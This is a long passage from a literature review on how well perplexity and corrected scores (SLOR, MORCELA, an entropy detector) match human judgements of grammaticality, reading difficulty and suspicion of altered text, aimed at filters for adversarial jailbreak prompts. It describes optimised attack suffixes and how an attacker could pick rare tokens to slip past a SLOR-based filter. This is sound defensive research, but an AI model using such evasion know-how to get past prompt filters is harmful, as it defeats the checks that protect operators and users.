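A model could represent grammaticality internally even if its output probabilities mix grammar with other factors. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for such a representation in 25 models from five families. They used the hidden state at the end of each sentence, the list of numbers that a model converts into probabilities for the next token.

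Their method is deliberately simple. They average the hidden states of many grammatical sentences, average those of many ungrammatical sentences, and take the difference:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

This difference defines a direction, θ. After centring the data, the method classifies a new sentence with hidden state *x* as grammatical if θ · *x* is positive. Because the method fits so little, success suggests that the model itself separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

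Li and Kim fitted the direction to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then applied it to 67 sets of sentences that test particular points of English grammar. It worked better than chance on 13% of the sets for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and on 94% for a model with 14 billion.

They then checked whether the method was only detecting probability by fitting the direction to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual relationship between probability and grammaticality. If the method had been tracking probability, accuracy should have fallen sharply, but the largest average drop for any model was 3.2 percentage points.

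Plausibility also had a small effect. A direction fitted to plausible sentences lost about one percentage point of accuracy, on average, when the researchers applied it to implausible ones. The direction occasionally worked for other properties too, such as whether a statement was true or an event conceivable, so it was not completely separate from general acceptability. Removing the part of the signal shared with those properties made little difference to how well it detected grammaticality.

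These results weaken both the claim that language models cannot distinguish grammar from likelihood and the case for perplexity. Li and Kim conclude that grammatical information in a hidden state may not reach the output probabilities. Perplexity uses only those probabilities, so it can be a poor summary of what the model has encoded about a sentence.

This does not mean that a filter should use hidden states instead. Even for the five models with the strongest signals, average accuracy on single English sentences was about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also detects grammaticality, and a grammatical prompt can still look suspicious.

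### When models agree with each other

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to the habit in psychology of treating surprisal from different models as interchangeable estimates of one quantity. Their objection is a reason for caution about scoring a prompt with several language models to guard against the quirks of one.

Researchers compared the next-word probabilities of three similarly sized models with people's guesses for 3,085 unfinished sentences. Pythia-160M matched people best, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between its probabilities and the share of people who gave each word. GPT-2 did almost as well. The two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, much higher than either model's correlation with people's guesses. A second scoring model may therefore add little independent evidence about human expectations.

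Agreement between models and people was weakest for improbable words, which raise perplexity most. This is partly because the cloze task works badly for such words. But it also means that models have been checked least against people in the range where perplexity filters set their thresholds.

The paper's main argument concerns how models reach their probabilities. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues examined the predictions at each one. In Pythia, the words that people had guessed became gradually more probable from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text, the predictions changed sharply just before the output. They conclude that a good statistical fit to human data does not explain how people understand sentences.

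That is a serious objection to surprisal as a psychological explanation, but not to using perplexity as a tool, because a measure can help predict whether reviewers will notice a prompt even if we don't know why it works. The low correlation with human guesses is the more relevant finding.

### Better prediction and worse fit to readers

If people and language models shared the same expectations, a model that predicted text better should also predict reading times better. Early studies found this pattern, but it reversed with larger models. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from three families, the largest with about 66 billion parameters.

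They used button-pressing times from 181 people who read short stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from basic factors such as word length and position, then added each model's surprisal and measured the improvement. In every model family and both datasets, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size. Larger models also had lower perplexity on the same texts, so lower perplexity went with worse predictions of reading time.

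The largest errors were on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" very low surprisal, but people still spend time reading the name. For several of these groups of words, average surprisal was more than 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest, so the largest model typically gave the word over four times the probability.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the reversal to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained 15 trillion, so large models can predict facts and set phrases that most readers have never met or have forgotten. They also retain earlier parts of a text almost perfectly. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023),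 Oh and Schuler found that how well model surprisal predicted reading times usually peaked after about two billion training tokens and then declined.

One finding counts against the memory explanation. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) gave models a form of forgetting meant to resemble human forgetting. The models learned language better, but their surprisal predicted reading times less accurately.

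Michaelov and Levy (2026) suggest another cause in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, reading times correlated best with how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Counts of longer sequences correlated less well. Neural models fitted reading times best at the point in training when their predictions most resembled those based on single-word and word-pair counts.

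The timing of reading may explain this. Readers' eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds of first landing on it. Brain recordings suggest that the word's meaning becomes active after 300 to 500 milliseconds, and that readers integrate it with the context and detect anomalies even later. The eyes must therefore often move on before the reader has worked out how the words fit together.

This is a problem for the argument that low-perplexity text reads smoothly and therefore seems natural. If Michaelov and Levy are right, reading times mostly reflect a quick, shallow response to neighbouring words, whereas judging that something is wrong depends on slower processes. A sentence made of common word pairs could be read quickly and still strike the reader as nonsense. The pair-count limit of Boreiko and colleagues might therefore predict reading speed rather well without predicting what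 a reviewer thinks of the prompt.

#### How secure is the reversal?

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues report that the original release of the Natural Stories data, the button-pressing times used by Oh and Schuler, matched each time with a word one position away from the correct one. The maintainers disclosed the error in May 2025. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses the corrected release, but many earlier studies, including that of Shain and colleagues, used the original. Readers in button-pressing tasks often slow down a word late anyway, which may be why nobody noticed the error sooner. Oh and Schuler also found the reversal in the eye-tracking data, so it does not depend on this dataset alone.

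Whether larger models predict human reading times better may depend on the kind of text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same data and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking results. Larger models predicted reading times better for a detective novel. For news reports, medium-sized or smaller models did best, and for Wikipedia-style passages the fit fell sharply at the largest sizes.

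The same study contains a more direct warning about comparing whole texts. Its descriptive figures include the perplexity of each set of texts under a single scoring model, along with how long people spent on each word in total:

| Texts | Perplexity | Average reading time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 60.9 | 282 ms |
| News reports | 46.6 | 290 ms |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 31.5 | 359 ms |

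People read the text with the highest perplexity fastest and the text with the lowest perplexity slowest. This was not a controlled comparison, because the readers also differed and people may read facts more carefully than a story. Within each set of texts, surprisal still helped predict reading times. But a relationship between words in the same text may not hold between different texts, and attack papers compare whole prompts.

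The reversal is a major problem for linguistic theory. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that if models estimate the probabilities behind real language, and reading difficulty depends on those probabilities, better estimates should predict difficulty better. For someone reviewing prompts, the effect on individual reading times is too small to matter much, but the reversal is relevant to choosing a scoring model. Replacing GPT-2 with a newer and more accurate model does not necessarily bring perplexity closer to human judgement, and may take it further away for text full of names, specialist facts or memorised passages.

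### Sentences that fool people

People also accept some sentences that do not make sense, which linguists call grammatical illusions. A well-known example is "More people have been to Russia than I have." Most people find it acceptable at first, and many need time to see the problem. "More people" sets up a comparison between numbers of people, but "than I have" does not supply a second number.

Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested models on this sentence type and two others in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* Model probabilities came closer to human judgements for an illusion that depends on sentence structure than for the comparison illusion, which depends more on meaning. No model or measure consistently matched people's responses.

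A more common illusion involves subject-verb agreement. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they connect the verb with "table" instead of "keys". Oh and Linzen report that language models make this mistake much less often than people do. The extra surprisal at "is" could therefore raise a text's perplexity even though many readers would not notice the error.

Mismatches in the other direction are probably more important. "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" is grammatical, but most readers lose track of who did what. According to Oh and Linzen, model probabilities do not predict the full slowdown at the main verb of such sentences. They also predict only mild difficulty for "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb and many readers have to start again. In the earlier example about the dog and the vet, models and readers had trouble at the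 same word, but that does not mean they had the same amount of trouble.

Illusions matter mainly for linguistic theory. A reviewer will rarely see the Russia sentence, and a missed agreement error is unlikely to determine whether a prompt looks like an attack. Sentences that are hard for people but easy for models matter slightly more in practice, because they show that low perplexity does not guarantee readability. But people usually attribute a tangled sentence to careless writing, and there is no evidence here that they take it for an attack.

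### When the most probable text is bad text

Text with lower perplexity can be less natural than text with higher perplexity. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents and used a search method to find highly probable continuations. The output was often bland and got stuck repeating the same phrases. Its perplexity was about 1.5, compared with about 12 for the human-written continuations.

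Each time a phrase is repeated, a language model gives a higher probability to another repetition. Oh and Linzen describe experiments in which models gave repeated passages probabilities close to 1. People predicted the repeated words much less accurately, and their reading did not speed up as much as it would have if they had remembered the first occurrence perfectly. The effect of repetition on models helps explain why perplexity dropped sharply when Wang and colleagues repeated the ends of Wikipedia passages.

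Holtzman and colleagues argue that people don't try to write the most probable text, because they avoid stating the obvious. Readers would learn nothing from a message they could predict completely. Ordinary text therefore regularly contains moderately surprising words, and text without them can seem mechanical.

Human ratings support this. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to judge machine-written text across a range of probabilities. Ratings improved as the text became more probable, up to a point, and then declined, which they called the "likelihood trap". The initial rise agrees with the case for perplexity as a rough guide, but beyond the peak, lower perplexity goes with lower ratings.

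Of the three mismatches, repetition is the most relevant to a person reviewing prompts, since anyone can see that a phrase appears twelve times in a row. Reviewers might not conclude that it is an attack, because song lyrics, forms and copying mistakes also contain repetition, but they would be unlikely to call it natural prose.

The problem is greatest when an automated search rewards low perplexity without limit. The search can then favour repetition or stock phrases over ordinary writing, and a paper that ranks attacks by perplexity alone would list the most repetitive prompts as the most natural. Comparing a prompt's perplexity with the usual range for human text of the same kind avoids this particular mistake, because a value of 1.5 would be as clearly unusual as one of 1,500.

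## The case for correcting perplexity before using it

Length and rare words lower a sentence's probability but don't necessarily make it sound worse to people. Researchers who want to correct perplexity accept most of the complaints against it, but they think a useful signal remains once they remove those effects.

### Subtracting word frequency

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". People find the two about equally acceptable, but "yak" is a much rarer word, so the second sentence is much less probable. Length causes a similar problem. Joining two acceptable sentences with "and" often gives another acceptable sentence, but its probability is only slightly higher than the product of the two sentences' probabilities.

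A fixed cut-off on sentence probability can't solve this, because it would always exclude some acceptable sentences. The probabilities of all possible sentences sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. A lower cut-off admits more sentences but still a finite number, and the number of acceptable sentences is unlimited.

Perplexity already deals with length to some extent, because it averages over tokens. To deal with word frequency as well, Lau and colleagues used the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein had proposed in 2012 for a different task. The calculation starts with the log probability that a language model gives the whole sentence *s*. It then works out what the log probability would be if context made no difference and each word *w* simply had its general frequency:

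$$\log p_u(s) = \sum_{w \in s} \log p_u(w)$$

SLOR is the difference between the two, divided by the number of words or tokens:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p_m(s) - \log p_u(s)}{|s|} = \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_u(s)}{\mathrm{PPL}_m(s)}$$

The second form follows because a log probability divided by length is the negative log of perplexity. SLOR therefore measures how much better the model predicts the sentence than word frequencies alone do, and a higher value is meant to indicate a more acceptable sentence.

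Take two invented sentences of eight tokens each:

| | Rarer words | Commoner words |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the model | −40 | −28 |
| Log probability of the words taken singly | −55 | −43 |
| Perplexity | 148 | 33 |
| SLOR | 1.875 | 1.875 |

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 100 would block the first sentence and pass the second. SLOR gives both sentences the same score, 15 / 8 = 1.875, because the difference between the two log probabilities is 15 for each. In each sentence, context makes a typical token about 6.5 times more probable than its frequency would suggest.

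SLOR corrects for rare words but not for unlikely content. It would help the customer who asked about an escritoire, and probably the one with the unusual surname. It would help less with the message about the parcel that arrived by canoe, because the event is stranger than the words. "A glass of cold laptops" would still have a low SLOR despite being grammatical, because it contains no rare words to correct for.

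### How well the scores match people's ratings

Lau and colleagues machine-translated ordinary sentences into another language and back to get sentences with a wide range of faults. Crowd workers then rated the results, giving an average of 12 to 16 usable ratings per sentence. The researchers also collected ratings for 133 example sentences from a linguistics textbook, after removing those that were odd in meaning rather than form.

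They trained several kinds of language model on about 100 million words each. The table gives the correlation between average ratings and three scores from a recurrent neural network, an older type of neural language model. The column for mean log probability shows how closely perplexity, on a logarithmic scale, tracks the ratings. The last column compares one randomly chosen person's rating of each sentence with the average of everyone else's.

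| Sentences | Log probability | Mean log probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Linguists' examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

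SLOR predicted ratings better than mean log probability on every set. For English Wikipedia, it accounts for about 32% of the variation in ratings, compared with 21% for mean log probability, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

The linguists' examples are the exception, because uncorrected log probability did better than SLOR on them. These sentences have fewer than ten words, and the fault often lies in a single word. A score based only on the worst word, using a model that uses only the preceding word as context, reached 0.45. On the translated sentences, whose faults are more varied, the same kind of score was one of the weaker word-level measures. Windowed perplexity can likewise be based on the average or the worst stretch, and the better option probably depends on how the faults are spread.

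Hu and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this approach, since even scores corrected for word frequency separated their pooled sentences only moderately well.

### Fitting the correction to people

SLOR assumes that word frequency deserves exactly as much weight as the model's own probability, and that dividing by length removes the effect of length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested both assumptions. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

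$$\mathrm{MORCELA}(s) = \frac{\log p_m(s) - \beta \log p_u(s) + \gamma}{|s|}$$

Here β sets the strength of the frequency correction and γ adjusts the length correction. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR. For each model, the researchers use linear regression to find the values of β and γ that best predict human ratings.

The ratings covered 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal, in matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable versions with equally plausible meanings. Tjuatja and colleagues used models from the Pythia and OPT families, with 14 million to 30 billion parameters. They fitted the numbers on four fifths of the sentences and tested them on the rest, rotating the split until every sentence had been in the test set.

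MORCELA matched the human ratings better than SLOR for every model. The gains were largest for the two biggest Pythia models, where its correlation with the ratings reached about 0.66. This was up to 0.33 higher than for uncorrected log probability and up to 0.17 higher than for SLOR. When the researchers split the human ratings into two random groups, the groups correlated at 0.86, so MORCELA still has plenty of room for improvement.

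SLOR overcorrected for both frequency and length. The best value of β was below 1 for every model, and it fell from about 0.89 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.65 for the largest. With β at 0.65, the two invented sentences no longer tie. The one with rarer words scores 0.53 lower, about a third of the original gap of 1.5 nats in mean log probability.

Larger models need less correction because they predict rare words better from context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but may be likely in a paper about that compound. Tjuatja and colleagues checked this explanation on about 100 million tokens and found that models with a smaller disadvantage on rare tokens generally had lower values of β and matched human ratings better.

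Oh and Schuler found the opposite for reading times, which larger models predicted worse. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that a rare word may slow readers down without making the sentence sound worse to them. If so, a large scoring model could predict reading speed poorly but acceptability better, and researchers should not choose a model for one based on a finding about the other.

People may still respond partly to frequency. *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) studies questions such as "What did Mary whine that John bought?" If such a question sounds odd partly because "whine that" is rare, fully correcting perplexity for frequency would discard some of the oddness that people hear. This is another reason to estimate the size of the correction instead of assuming it.

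The length term, γ, is harder to apply to prompts. Adjusting γ alone produced most of MORCELA's gain over SLOR, while adjusting β alone produced little or none. For the largest Pythia model, γ is about 11.6, which adds 1.45 to the score of an eight-token sentence but only 0.12 to that of a 100-token prompt. Much of the improvement may therefore disappear on long prompts. The fitted values may not hold for them either, because the longest sentence in the ratings had 34 tokens.

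MORCELA is also less practical than perplexity in one respect, because it needs human ratings before anyone can use it. Parameters fitted to isolated English sentences may not suit code, other languages or chat messages, so each new kind of text could require more ratings.

### Are neural models necessary?

If the corrections account for much of the agreement between perplexity and human judgments, a simple model might be enough. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (Wang, Kelly and Reitter, 2019) tested this on 744 sentences from essays by non-native speakers of English, each with five ratings. The best simple model, which predicted each word from only the three before it, reached a correlation of 0.528 with the ratings, and the recurrent neural network reached 0.527.

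Both figures depend heavily on spelling. The researchers corrected the spelling before scoring each sentence, then lowered the score according to the number of misspelled words. For the simple model, this raised the correlation from 0.315 to 0.465, and subtracting word frequency raised it further to 0.528. Dividing by length as well, as SLOR does, lowered it to 0.469. The researchers suggest that length mattered differently in Lau and colleagues' data because those sentences came from machine translation.

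The two sets of results also disagree about whether neural models do better than simpler ones. On the translated sentences from the British National Corpus, Lau and colleagues' neural network had a SLOR correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.41 for a model using three preceding words. Essays by learners contain many spelling mistakes and local errors, which a simple model may catch as well as a neural one.

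Wang, Kelly and Reitter also compared models' perplexity with how well their scores agreed with people's ratings. As a model trained, its perplexity fell and its correlation with the ratings tended to rise. But across three kinds of neural network, the one with the lowest perplexity was not the one that agreed best with people. Perplexity was therefore a much weaker guide to agreement with people between kinds of network than within one kind.

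Their answer to the question in the title is probably out of date, because they used small recurrent networks and Tjuatja and colleagues found that agreement generally improved with model size. It still lends some support to scoring models that need little compute, such as Boreiko and colleagues' n-gram threat model, although that one considers only one preceding token.

### No test on adversarial prompts

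Apparently no one has published a test of SLOR or MORCELA on adversarial prompts. The closest evidence comes from attacks on sentiment classifiers, programs that label a review as positive or negative. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) scored altered reviews with a log probability corrected for length but not for word frequency. They divided by a number that grows more slowly than length, which fits the later finding that dividing by length itself corrects too much.

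Xu and colleagues subtracted the original review's score from the altered review's score. They also showed crowd workers altered reviews from three attacks, with 50 examples for each attack at each of two strengths, and asked how natural each text sounded. They describe the agreement between the scores and the ratings as good, but they give no correlation. A filter could not do the same subtraction, because it would not have the original text.

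The corrected score also failed in places. One attack usually produced incoherent text, yet in one condition its output scored slightly higher on average than the original reviews. That output shared almost no wording with the reviews. Xu and colleagues had first tried a neural classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. A scorer trained on ordinary good and bad sentences may be unreliable on text from an automated search.

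SLOR could have a similar weakness. Suppose the tokens in a strange passage average 10 nats of surprisal in context and 14 nats from frequency alone. The passage has a perplexity of about 22,000, but its SLOR is 4, far better than the 1.875 of the two invented sentences. A list of chemical names might score like this, and a filter should accept it. But readers might well find a suffix made of rare tokens suspicious, and an attacker who knew that a filter used SLOR would have a reason to choose such tokens.

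### Looking for a change instead of a high level

A detector published in May 2026 looks for a point where the text changes, rather than correcting for word frequency (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*). It is based on the observation that an optimised suffix often raises the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and keeps it raised, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt looks normal.

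They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is the surprisal a model expects on average before it sees the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum covers every token *v* that could come next. Entropy is low after "The children went outside to", because the model can assign most of the probability to "play". It is higher after "My sister bought a", because many words could follow. Unlike surprisal, entropy does not depend on which word actually comes next.

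The detector then works in four steps:

1. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, and takes the median as a baseline. It also measures how widely the values usually spread around the median.
2. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the baseline from the entropy and divides by the spread. The result, *Z*, is positive where the model is less certain than usual.
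3. It keeps a running total that can never fall below zero: $W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t)$.
4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Its estimate of where the suffix begins is the token after the total was last at zero.

In this invented example, the baseline is 2 nats, the spread is 1 and the threshold is 3.5:

| Token | Entropy | *Z* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
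| 2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 (alarm) |

Token 2 has the highest entropy, but the next token's value cancels it out. The later values are less extreme, but they add up because none of them brings the total back down. The detector would place the start of the suffix at token 4.

#### Results on prompts with matched perplexity

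The benchmark has 1,012 adversarial prompts for each of six models. Of these, 200 come from a type of gradient-guided search that produces gibberish, and the other 812 come from four newer attack families. Half of the 1,012 innocent prompts are multilingual questions and half are general instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose them to match the spread of perplexities in three of the attack families designed to produce fluent text.

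Whole-prompt perplexity therefore had no chance of working, and its AUC stayed between 0.46 and 0.51. For windowed perplexity, they tried five window lengths and reported the best for each model. They also report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

| Model | Best windowed perplexity (F1 / AUC) | Entropy detector (F1 / AUC) |
|---|---|---|
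| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

The improvement is modest on some models and near zero on Vicuna-7B. Even the higher F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the prompts are attacks and a filter that flagged everything would score 0.67. The detector was better at finding the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where it raised the alarm only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters.

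When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with surprisal in the same running total on LLaMA-2-7B, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87, so the earlier improvement did not depend on entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. The result suggests that token surprisals contain a good deal of information about these attacks, and that perplexity loses much of it by averaging them.

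The detector's lead over windowed perplexity also depended on having examples of each attack. When the researchers set the threshold without examples from one attack family and then tested on that family, the standard version of the detector did no better than the best windowed filter, and slightly worse by F1. A more sensitive version had a small lead.

#### When innocent text has higher perplexity than attacks

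In harder tests, the researchers chose innocent prompts with two or three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. Technical or multilingual messages could have perplexity this high in practice. The detector's average F1 across the six models barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.82, while windowed perplexity's average fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

A separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, with 724 attacks and just under 800 innocent prompts, gives the error rates:

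| Perplexity of innocent prompts | Entropy detector: attacks caught / innocent prompts flagged | Windowed perplexity: attacks caught / innocent prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same as attacks | 84% / 29% | 82% / 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% / 20% | 80% / 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% / 18% | 100% / 99% |

Windowed perplexity collapses in the last row partly because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise F1, and flagging everything gives a fairly good F1 when about half of the prompts are attacks. But the windowed filter's AUC also fell, from 0.81 to 0.67, so it became worse at ranking attacks above ordinary prompts. The researchers also set new thresholds for each condition, whereas an operator might keep the same threshold while users' messages changed.

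An 18% false positive rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks prompts, so the detector is more useful for deciding which prompts need a slower check. In simulated traffic where 4% of prompts were attacks, using it this way avoided 42% of calls to one guard model and 34% of calls to another, without lowering F1.

### Closer to people, or only better at catching attacks?

SLOR and MORCELA bring probability closer to human judgement, at least for single sentences whose faults are mostly grammatical, so they are plausible candidates for measuring the fluency of readable attacks. But they do not measure suspiciousness, and a grammatical instruction in the middle of an invoice may still look like an attack. The scorers in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) address this more directly because they are trained on ratings of suspicion.

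The entropy detector has no comparable support. The paper describing it states that jailbreaks can work "while appearing benign to a casual observer", but it did not test this with any observers. There is also little reason to expect entropy to match a reader's impression word by word, because it is high wherever many continuations are possible, even after ordinary text such as "My sister bought a". For now, the evidence supports entropy only as a better detector of certain suffixes.

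A sustained rise in uncertainty might still coincide with a change that people notice, such as a sudden shift in topic or style. Researchers could test this by asking readers to mark where a prompt seems to change and comparing the marks with the detector's estimate of where the suffix begins. To test SLOR, they could show people prompts with equal perplexity but different SLOR values, mixed with benign messages, and ask which look altered.

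## What makes readers suspect that a text was altered

Perplexity, corrected or not, can serve as a proxy for a reviewer's suspicion only if it rises with the things that make people suspicious. Most research on what makes people suspicious concerns an older and simpler attack than a jailbreak, in which the attacker changes some words or letters in a film or product review so that a sentiment classifier mislabels it. Each altered text has an unaltered original, so researchers can also measure how often people wrongly suspect the originals.

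### Why suspicion needs its own measure

Morris and colleagues listed four requirements that an altered text may have to meet: keeping its meaning, keeping its grammar, sharing most of its characters with the original, and looking unmodified, which they called non-suspicion. The attacker's purpose determines which of these matter. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Non-suspicion is irrelevant for an illegally shared PDF, because people who download it may know that somebody has altered it and not mind.

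Their altered line of Shakespeare showed why non-suspicion has to be judged separately from grammar and meaning. A real attack similarly changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The result is grammatical and fairly close in meaning, but few reviewers would write it.

Morris and colleagues showed judges a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences from film reviews and asked which ones a computer had altered. The altered sentences came from TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. Judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure includes the real sentences that judges accepted, so it is not the share of altered sentences that looked suspicious.

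The researchers then restricted TextFooler to very close synonyms and made it reject any change that an automatic grammar checker marked as a new error. Judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%, so more than half of their advantage over guessing had probably come from errors in grammar and meaning. The remaining advantage may have come from errors the checker missed or from something else that made judges suspicious. The stricter attack fooled the classifier in only 10.6% of attempts, down from 86.6%.

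### How often people suspect altered text

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger survey with 378 participants and nine attacks that replace words. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five original and five altered texts, one at a time, and said whether a human had written each one or a computer had altered it.

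Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. On an equal mix of the two, they would have been right about 69% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy Morris and colleagues found.

People could often tell that something was wrong with a text without being able to say where. When participants called a text computer-altered, they also marked the words they thought had changed, and they found 45.28% of the changed words in those texts. If the altered texts they accepted had similar numbers of changes, they spotted only about 27% of all the changed words without help. When the researchers showed them other altered texts and told them exactly how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

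Suspicion depended strongly on whether people understood the text:

| How clear the meaning was to the participant | Altered texts called computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

Readers found altered texts with a very clear meaning barely more suspicious than the average original. The same people rated both clarity and suspicion, so a reader who already distrusted a text may also have called it unclear. Still, the result gives some support to perplexity as a measure of how natural a text looks, since words that make no sense in context are usually improbable. The support is limited because a text can also be meaningless without containing any very improbable word, as in the earlier example made of common word pairs.

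The results on grammar are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were *less* likely to suspect altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors. But they asked people whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, and they may have reversed the answers in their analysis. If so, people suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought grammatical.

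This explanation would also account for two other odd results. According to the paper, as attacks changed more words, people reported fewer errors but a grammar checker found more. People also reported the fewest errors for one attack when they read its texts alone, but the most for that same attack when they compared its texts with the originals. The questionnaire's wording does not settle whether the explanation is right, but the grammar result is too uncertain to be evidence for or against perplexity.

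### Suspicion by degrees

Tonni and colleagues considered a yes-or-no question too coarse, because readers may be slightly suspicious of one text and certain about another. They took 603 film reviews from a collection with an average length of about 21 words and made four altered versions of each. Crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). No batch contained two versions of the same review.

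| Version | Kind of change | Mean suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.05 | 17% |
| Alzantot | Synonyms, chosen with help from a language model | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms, chosen from word lists based on similarity of use | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi | Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | Words proposed by a language model | 2.68 | 35% |
| All altered versions | | 2.42 | 27% |

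Every average score is on the human side of 3, which means "uncertain". Readers found texts altered by BAE or by typing errors significantly more suspicious than the originals. For the two synonym attacks, the difference was just short of significant.

These raters were far less likely than Dyrmishi's participants to notice alterations, perhaps because the alterations were less noticeable. They gave TextFooler's sentences a 4 or 5 only slightly more often than the originals, whereas Dyrmishi's participants suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. Tonni and colleagues point out that if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the share of altered texts suspected rises to about 70%, closer to the earlier survey's result. But by that standard, 61% of the originals also count as suspected, nearly three times the share of originals suspected in Dyrmishi's survey.

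One possible explanation is how much of each text was altered. Dyrmishi's team deliberately spread its texts across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, and found that suspicion increased with the number of changed words. Tonni and colleagues don't describe balancing their texts this way.

#### Do people agree?

Three people rated each of 315 sentences. Their ratings differed from the median rating for each sentence by 0.61 on average, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1.33 is the maximum. All three raters agreed on only 43 sentences. Three native English speakers from the researchers' circle, who did not know the purpose of the study, agreed no more closely on a smaller sample, with an average difference of 0.65.

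Tonni and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is hard but that people share some intuition about it. They seem to share only a little, because the value would have been about 0.70 if three raters had picked scores at random, using each score as often as the whole group did. If individuals disagree this much, no automatic measure can predict one reader's suspicion well, though it might still predict the average of many readers.

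#### The effect of expecting alterations

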